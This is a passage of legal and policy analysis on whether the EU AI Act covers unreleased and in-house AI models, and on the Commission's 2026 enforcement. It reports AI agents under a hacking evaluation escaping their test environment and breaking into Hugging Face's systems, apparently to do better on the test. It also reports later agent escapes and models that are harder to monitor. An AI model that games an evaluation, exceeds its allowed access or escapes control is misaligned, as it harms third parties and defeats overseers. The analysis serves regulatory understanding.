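A developer can lose control of what a model does even without sharing the model's parameters. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Under the product-safety framing, the law can mostly wait until a product goes on sale, because a prototype teddy bear in a factory can't choke a child at home. Recital 110 of the AI Act, by contrast, states that systemic risks can arise along a model's entire lifecycle, which includes the months before anyone outside the company can use it.

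### Provisions for and against covering unreleased models

| Provision | Content | Does it favour covering an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | The Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market; "putting into service" is a trigger only for AI systems | No |
| Article 2(8) | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service, but tests in real-world conditions are not exempt | No, except for real-world tests |
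| Article 3(63) | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market | No |
| Article 52 | A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold | Yes |
| Article 55 | Developers in the upper tier must assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use | Yes |
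| Recital 97 | Duties start with placing on the market, but some in-house uses count as that | Partly |

Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption would cover a developer that uses its model to reorder office supplies, but not one that uses it to rank its own job applicants. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Taken literally, this would remove the exemption for the most capable models, but a recital cannot override an article.

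The Commission's guidelines go further than the Blue Guide, under which a manufacturer that makes a product for its own use has not placed it on the market. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that the guidelines list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. The Commission's FAQ limits this to processes that are essential for a product or service offered to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission thus treats these conditions as grounds for applying the law, although the recital mentions them only as limits on an exemption.

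### When lifecycle duties begin

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts when its large pre-training run begins, PPC Land reports. The Code of Practice asks signatories to assess systemic risks from that point, and to continue developing a model only if they find the risks acceptable. Their Model Reports must also describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

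Suppose a developer trains an upper-tier model from January to June, tests it in July and starts selling it in the EU in September. On one reading of the Act, the sale makes the developer responsible for the whole period, so it must be able to show that it was already assessing risks in January. But on this reading the AI Office has no authority over the model in July, and never gains any if the developer cancels the release. On the other reading, the duties apply from January whether or not the developer ever sells the model.

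Pistillo warns against confusing the question of which models the Act covers with the question of what the developer of a covered model must do before release. The Code's lifecycle measures concern only the second. This is right, because a voluntary code for complying with the Act cannot extend the Act itself. The duty to notify is better evidence that some obligations apply before a model is sold, since the Act imposes it directly and a developer may have to fulfil it before training ends. However, this duty could still apply only to models that the developer intends to sell in the EU.

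### The legal dispute over in-house use

Pistillo's chapter (May 2026 version) is the most detailed analysis of internal deployment, the use of a model only inside the company that made it. Pistillo concludes that the Act probably covers much of this use, though the question remains open.

Under the main argument, a model becomes part of an AI system when a company connects it to software, data and other tools so that it can write code or run experiments. The European Commission similarly says that AI agents typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems because they have an interface. Once the company puts the system into service for its own use "in the Union", recital 97 treats the model inside it as placed on the market, and the model duties apply.

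Pistillo prefers this route to a broader reading, in which "placing on the market" would itself include any business use by the developer. That reading would leave hardly any difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", although the Act uses both terms.

The words "in the Union" are a weak point in the argument. An American developer whose staff in Paris use an in-house coding agent might meet the condition, but one that restricts the agent to its California office might not. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply to the second company if employees in the EU use the agent's output. However, that rule covers AI systems, and extending the argument to the duties for models requires a further step.

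Article 2(6) may also exempt models and systems that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research differently. To decide what counts as scientific research, he draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which defines it as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. The equivalent in AI might be a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it. A model that the company also uses to improve its products would not qualify.

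He admits that scale is a doubtful test of whether a project is scientific research, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is used for science. EU data protection law also defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development. But a company would struggle to show that research was the *sole* purpose of a model it planned to sell.

Lawyers also disagree about how much pre-deployment work Article 2(8) excludes from the Act. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in an earlier summary that both the main training run and later training fall outside the Act. Pistillo's chapter leaves open whether the exclusion covers all or only some of these activities. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

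Zhang Ying reads the Act more narrowly in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Zhang combines the Act's definitions of a general-purpose model, a provider and placing on the market, and concludes that an unreleased model has no provider in the legal sense, so no one has Chapter V duties for it. Zhang regards this as a gap in a law written for finished models.

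Pistillo replies that such readings produce a strange result. If the Act covered in-house systems but exempted those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's weaker systems but not its strongest. This is a good reason to doubt that legislators wanted the exemption, though they may not have thought about the problem.

### Which models were involved in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills when the models reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to do better on the test. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI confirmed two models were involved, including its flagship, Sol. MLex (2026) describes the models as unreleased. That seems right for the second model, but whether Sol was unreleased at the time depends on the dates.

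Sol belongs to the GPT-5.6 series. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI previewed the series to a small group of partners on 26 June and delayed a wider release at the US government's request. Only a limited number of American companies had access before the public release. That release was expected on Thursday 9 July, according to stol.it's *OpenAI will am Donnerstag neues KI-Modell freigeben*. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the evaluation that led to the break-in began on 9 July.

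A preview for American companies would not normally place a model on the EU market. But if the release went ahead as planned and included the EU, Sol went on sale there the day the evaluation started. The second model had not been placed on the market unless OpenAI's own use of it counted.

### The case that the Act covered the incident

The argument for coverage is strongest for Sol, because Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model is placed on the market and Sol was already on sale. Even if OpenAI ran the test on a version of Sol with weaker safeguards, that version would count as the same model under the guidelines, because the original developer had made the changes. OpenAI would then have been subject to all the duties in Article 55 during the attack, including the duty to reduce risks from the model's use. It had also signed the Code, whose security measures against insiders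 can apply to the model itself.

Even a careful developer can have an accident, so an incident covered by the Act isn't necessarily a breach of it. OpenAI could also argue that the unreleased model did most of the damage. The AI Office would have to find out which model did what and what precautions OpenAI had taken.

The Commission has suggested two ways the Act might apply to the second model. It told MLex that internal use such as this testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. According to Hardwareluxx, an official also told Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Act could apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

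The argument from internal use covers too much if it rests on the testing alone. A safety test is arguably essential for selling a model, so it could meet the Commission's condition for internal processes. But then almost every test before release would place the model on the market, and Article 2(8) would exempt little. The argument is stronger if OpenAI was already using the second model for everyday work in the EU.

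The argument that an escaped model has been placed on the market has a different problem. Placing a product on the market means supplying it, and OpenAI didn't supply its model to Hugging Face by losing control of it.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. A supporter of his view could argue that the agents were no longer under test once they entered another company's systems, or that the test had become one in real-world conditions. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. Even if the exemption in Article 2(8) no longer applied, the supervisor would still have to show that the model had been placed on the market, because losing the exemption would not by itself make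 the Act's obligations apply.

### The case that it did not

Hardwareluxx reports that experts thought the Act did not apply to these incidents because it exempts testing before release. For the second model, this is the more natural reading of the text. Articles 2(1), 2(8) and 3(63) all make coverage depend on placement on the market, while most of the support for applying the Act comes from a recital and non-binding guidelines.

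Sol's involvement makes the same conclusion much harder to defend for the incident as a whole. OpenAI would have to show that Sol was not yet on the EU market, or that its part in the attack was too small to matter. If Sol went on sale only after the attack, a few days' delay could put the same break-in by the same model outside the law.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the July incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones. An attack involving only unreleased models is an obvious example of an incident they might not have to report. The Commission learned of the July incident, and of three later cases that Anthropic found in its own tests, before the public did. An official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent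 hacks* said both companies had informed the Commission. Companies can report incidents voluntarily, so this doesn't settle whether the Act required them to.

The Commission has since requested information from more than 30 developers. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were still contesting the Act's reach.

### Reasons to keep the market trigger

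The point at which an experiment becomes internal deployment is much harder to identify than the start of sales, especially if engineers begin using a half-trained model to check their own code. Companies outside the EU already face similar uncertainty. The law firm Slaughter and May warns that they may be unable to control where people use a system's output, which makes the Act a potentially open-ended risk for them. The Commission's promise to judge incidents one by one adds to the uncertainty. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

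Freedom of research is another reason not to start the duties at training. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act can already burden academics who publish models or code alongside their papers, and that they lack the time, money and expertise to comply. Duties that began at training would affect even academics who publish nothing. This is a strong objection to extending the duties for all general-purpose models, but a weaker one to extending them only for the upper tier, since hardly any university can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP.

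The EU's powers set another limit, since a model that a company trains and uses only in California has no obvious connection with the internal market. But internal-market law can apply without a sale. REACH rests on the same treaty power and covers the manufacture and use of chemicals as well as their sale, with lighter rules for research. The EU could therefore regulate laboratories on its own territory, but regulating a foreign laboratory with no European customers would be much harder to justify.

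Existing security law might also be enough, although criminal law mostly applies after the damage is done and standards help only if someone enforces them. Thallam (2026) writes in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the test environments in the recent incidents were faulty and that companies could have prevented the failures by following years-old cybersecurity standards. Zhang notes that a person who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes.

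### Reasons to move it earlier

An AI agent that can operate other computers can now do a lot of harm before its maker supplies it to anyone, but the product-law trigger is based on the assumption that a product cannot. Lagodinsky said the risk arises with "technological availability" and not when a model becomes available to the public. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes the July incident as a real example of the systemic risk the Act was designed to address.

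A company's most capable model is also often one it hasn't released. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Companies also use these models to help build their successors. A developer that kept its best model for this purpose could gain most of the benefit while avoiding supervision.

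Some American states partly regulate models before release. California requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Illinois's law also covers development, according to Huxiu. But the main disclosure duties in both states still begin with deployment.

The EU could extend to unreleased models only the duties that matter before release, which are assessing systemic risks, securing the model and reporting serious incidents. Documentation for customers and the public summary of training data could wait until the model has customers. The extension could also apply only to companies that already sell an upper-tier model in the EU, and cover any comparable models they run in-house. This would work more like banking supervision, which covers the whole institution, and would give companies a clear test of whether the law applies. It would also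 avoid most of the difficulty with foreign laboratories, though it would miss a developer that had never sold anything in Europe. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. Until then, the Commission could state in its guidelines which in-house uses count as placing on the market, and whether testing ever does.

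## 2026: product rules postponed, model rules enforced

Since 2 August 2026, developers of general-purpose models have had a supervisor that can demand documents, test their models and fine them. A company that builds a hiring tool on one of those models has no high-risk duties until 2 December 2027. The 2024 Act set the same start date for both, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect a few days before 2 August, postponed the high-risk duties.

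| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems listed by use, such as CV tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
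| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

Some rules for finished systems went ahead. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since August chatbots have had to identify themselves as machines and deepfakes have had to carry a label. The ban in the last row is new. Like the bans in the 2021 draft, it applies to what a system does, whichever model it runs on.

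### Why the high-risk rules had to wait

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, due that year, were late. Several member states had also not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

Standards are optional, so the maker of a program that ranks job applicants could have complied without them. But it would have had to decide for itself what level of accuracy was appropriate, and perhaps start again when the standard came out. The Commission first wanted the rules to start applying once standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan for but which apply even if the standards aren't ready.

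The model rules didn't have to wait because the Code of Practice was already serving in place of a standard, and because Chapter V requires no outside examiners. This is awkward for the three governments that objected to "un-tested norms" for models in 2023, since the familiar product-law method turned out to be the incomplete one. But the comparison makes the model rules look better than they are. The Code was quicker to finish partly because it lets each developer set its own limits on risk, whereas a standard for hiring tools is supposed to set those limits itself.

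For the CV toolmaker, the delay is 16 months. Meanwhile, it can ask the model's developer for the documentation that Article 53 requires, but the Article 25 requirement for a written agreement on technical help is postponed. Tools sold before the new date will generally stay outside the high-risk rules until their makers significantly change the design, so the delay also increases the number of tools those rules don't cover. A rejected applicant can still rely on equality and data protection law, but neither requires the toolmaker to test its product before selling it.

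The European Commission lists several simplifications in its FAQ on the Omnibus. Companies get more freedom in how they monitor products after sale, and less paperwork when they register a system that works in a high-risk area but does nothing high-risk there. Providers and deployers can also process sensitive personal data to detect bias. This could help the toolmaker, which can't check whether its tool marks down applicants of a particular ethnic origin without knowing which applicants have that origin.

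Makers of regulated products must still reconcile two sets of rules. A toy company whose AI is a safety component must fit the AI Act's requirements into the assessment it already does under toy law, and it has eight months longer to comply than the maker of the CV tool. Inspectors for each type of product keep their role, although the Omnibus centralised supervision elsewhere. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a model's developer builds on its own model, as well as AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines.

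### From a letter to a fine

The Commission's powers over models range from requesting information to imposing fines. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents required by Articles 53 and 55 and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer can have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send.

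The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate any general-purpose model if documents alone don't show whether the developer complies. The office can also evaluate upper-tier models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluations and can request access to the model through an API (the interface other software uses to reach it) or by other means, including source code.

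Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't say this, and whether it is true depends on when an unreleased model falls under the Act, which is unresolved.

The third step is to request changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, such as completing the documentation
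- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of an upper-tier model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

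Article 93 is oddly drafted. Its first item omits Article 55, which contains the upper tier's duties, so the Commission can't use that item to make a developer guard its model properly against theft. The article requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for safeguards, but none before a recall, which is far more drastic. It says only that any measure must be necessary and appropriate, though a court would probably expect the Commission to have tried something milder first.

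The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while a start-up with €30 million could in theory be fined €15 million, half its annual turnover. According to a law firm's article on the legal site Mondaq, the breach must be intentional or negligent, and refusing information or obstructing an evaluation can also lead to a fine. The 3% limit is half the 6% that very large platforms face under the Digital Services Act.

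Some models are not yet subject to enforcement. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, advises developers to check which of their models were on the market before 2 August 2025, because those have until August 2027 to comply.

Mondaq reports that the AI Office can also inspect a provider's premises and interview people where it is the only supervisor of a finished system. These powers could therefore cover a chatbot whose developer also made the model inside it. Articles 91 to 93 don't give the AI Office these powers over models. To find out what happened in a laboratory during a model's testing, it can use those articles to request documents and access to the model, but not to visit.

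### Recalling a model that anyone can copy

When a toy company recalls a teddy bear, it gets back only the bears that shops and parents return. A recall can work better for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off every customer in the EU within minutes, including toymakers and hospitals that depend on the model. That would stop the danger but might break many harmless products, which is one reason to try other measures first.

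It is much less useful for a model whose parameters (its "weights") are public. The developer can delete its own copy and ask sites such as Hugging Face to do the same, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers, and anyone who has one can upload it again. Returning a file also doesn't remove it from the sender's computer.

The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, as a measure *aiming* to get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. If that definition applied by analogy to models, a developer that had done everything it could might have carried out a recall even though thousands of copies still worked.

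Such a recall would still stop downloads from the official source and warn companies that the model has a serious fault. Some would switch to another model, since continuing to sell products built on a recalled one would look bad in court. But an Article 93 request is addressed to the model's provider and doesn't by itself bind the companies that have built on the model. The authority responsible for an unsafe hiring tool would have to act separately to take it off the market. The recall also wouldn't stop someone who had already downloaded the model to plan a cyberattack.

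The decision that matters for an open model therefore comes before publication. The Act and the Code partly reflect this, but neither gives the AI Office the right to approve a release. A fine after publication can punish the developer and deter others, but it can't undo the release.

### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within the month to request information from AI developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, on requests sent that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post of hers, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents,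 l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

The Commission sent one set of requests to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models physically and against hackers, including, Virkkunen said, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor how a model is used after release. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but she told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

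The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions. The summary had been compulsory for new models for a year, and it is among the easier duties in Chapter V. Some of these companies may have had only older models and so not been late. Still, many developers seem to have done little about the rules while nobody could fine them.

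The letters were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, says they were not that simple. In the rules for AI systems, Mondaq explains, "simple" has a legal meaning. A company may leave such a request unanswered and risks a fine only if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. Under Article 91, which makes no such distinction for models, the developer "shall supply" the information. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not responding, but Mondaq treats ignoring the first as sufficient grounds for a fine, so it would be risky for a developer to treat the request as optional.

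### Questions about the incidents

In the autumn, the Commission turned to cases of AI agents escaping from tests, including the July attack on Hugging Face. Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. She told its members about agents that had escaped the control of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported three days later that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

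Several outlets, including Punto Informatico and Euronews, called this an investigation, which it was in a loose sense. But Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step when she met journalists in Lisbon in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by then the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was analysing their replies.

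On Friday 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the two companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

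Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for the Code's reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, because a developer can't report an attack it hasn't noticed.

In Lisbon she also told journalists that the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. That goes too far, because the Code, not the Act, usually requires outside testers. The difference may not matter much for OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the Code, but it could matter a great deal for Meta, which did not, if the Commission ever fined it for testing a model only in-house.

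### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. Even if all 36 worked only on the companies that received a copyright request, there would be about one person per company.

The Office's staff have help from a scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and that the adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and its alerts can lead to an evaluation. But its members have other jobs, so they can't replace staff who read Model Reports full-time.

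Complaints are another source of information. The Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The CV toolmaker can use that channel if its supplier refuses to provide the documentation. The toolmaker will know about missing documents, and perhaps about faults found in its own tests. An employee of the model's developer is more likely to know about a safety test that the developer left out of its report.

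In November, three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent the EU's heads of government an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They wanted the Commission to go beyond asking questions if necessary and use its other powers, up to removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers declare, for example about training compute and evaluation results. I think the second demand is more important. At present a developer estimates its own compute, runs many of its own tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a supervisor that can't repeat any of this work has to trust the developer.

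All of this could happen under the Act as it stands. Other ideas would require amending it, such as Qureshi and colleagues' suggestion that the Commission could designate specialised biological models, or extending the upper tier's duties to models that a company uses only in-house. The Omnibus showed that the Parliament and the Council can amend the Act quickly when a deadline is close, but they used it mainly to relieve the makers of AI systems and left model developers' main duties unchanged.

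American pressure makes forceful enforcement politically risky. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act. A Commission official told her that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, said they wanted to put this on record before the first decisions, and expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The Commission was still gathering information nearly four months in, according to Uuk.

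That is not necessarily weakness, because information requests come first in the Act, the replies were only a few weeks old, and a court might overturn a fine based on a poor understanding of the July attack. If the Commission is still asking questions in the summer of 2027, that will be much harder to defend.

### What the new liability law adds

The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive it replaces covered software. The new one lists software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

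A manufacturer is liable for the harm its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data.

The Product Liability Directive doesn't name AI models, but it covers intangible components, and a model built into a product very probably counts as one. Suppose the talking bear tells a four-year-old to put a battery in her mouth, and she does. Her parents can claim on her behalf from the toy company. If a defect in the model made the bear defective, they can also claim from the model's developer. The developer has a defence if the model's defect came from the bear's design or from the toy company's instructions to the developer.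 Companies also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from software updates under their control, such as a developer's changes to its model.

The parents would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Since they can't look inside a model, the directive lets a court order the companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if they don't. A court must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, and until they apply, nobody can rely on a breach of them. The courts will have to decide whether the duties in Article 55 count as product safety requirements.

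The directive does little for the rejected job applicant, because discrimination and purely financial loss don't by themselves give rise to a claim. Hugging Face couldn't claim either, since only individuals can. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the toy company had used such a model, it alone would have been liable for the model's defects. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

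There is a respectable argument for relying more on liability. A court doesn't need an agreed test for safe models to compensate an injured child, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for dangers regulators have missed. The company may also know its model better than 36 officials do. Liability could work well alongside the product rules for ordinary injuries from AI products, as it has for toys.

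It works much less well for the risks that put a model in the upper tier. A major cyberattack could cause more damage than the developer could pay for, and beyond that point the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful. Damage to an election causes no injury that the directive recognises. A developer whose unreleased model escapes can argue that it never placed the model on the market, which is a defence under the directive and also the main argument against applying the AI Act. Victims would also have to find out whose agent had harmed them, which may be difficult if, as Virkkunen said, the company doesn't always know.
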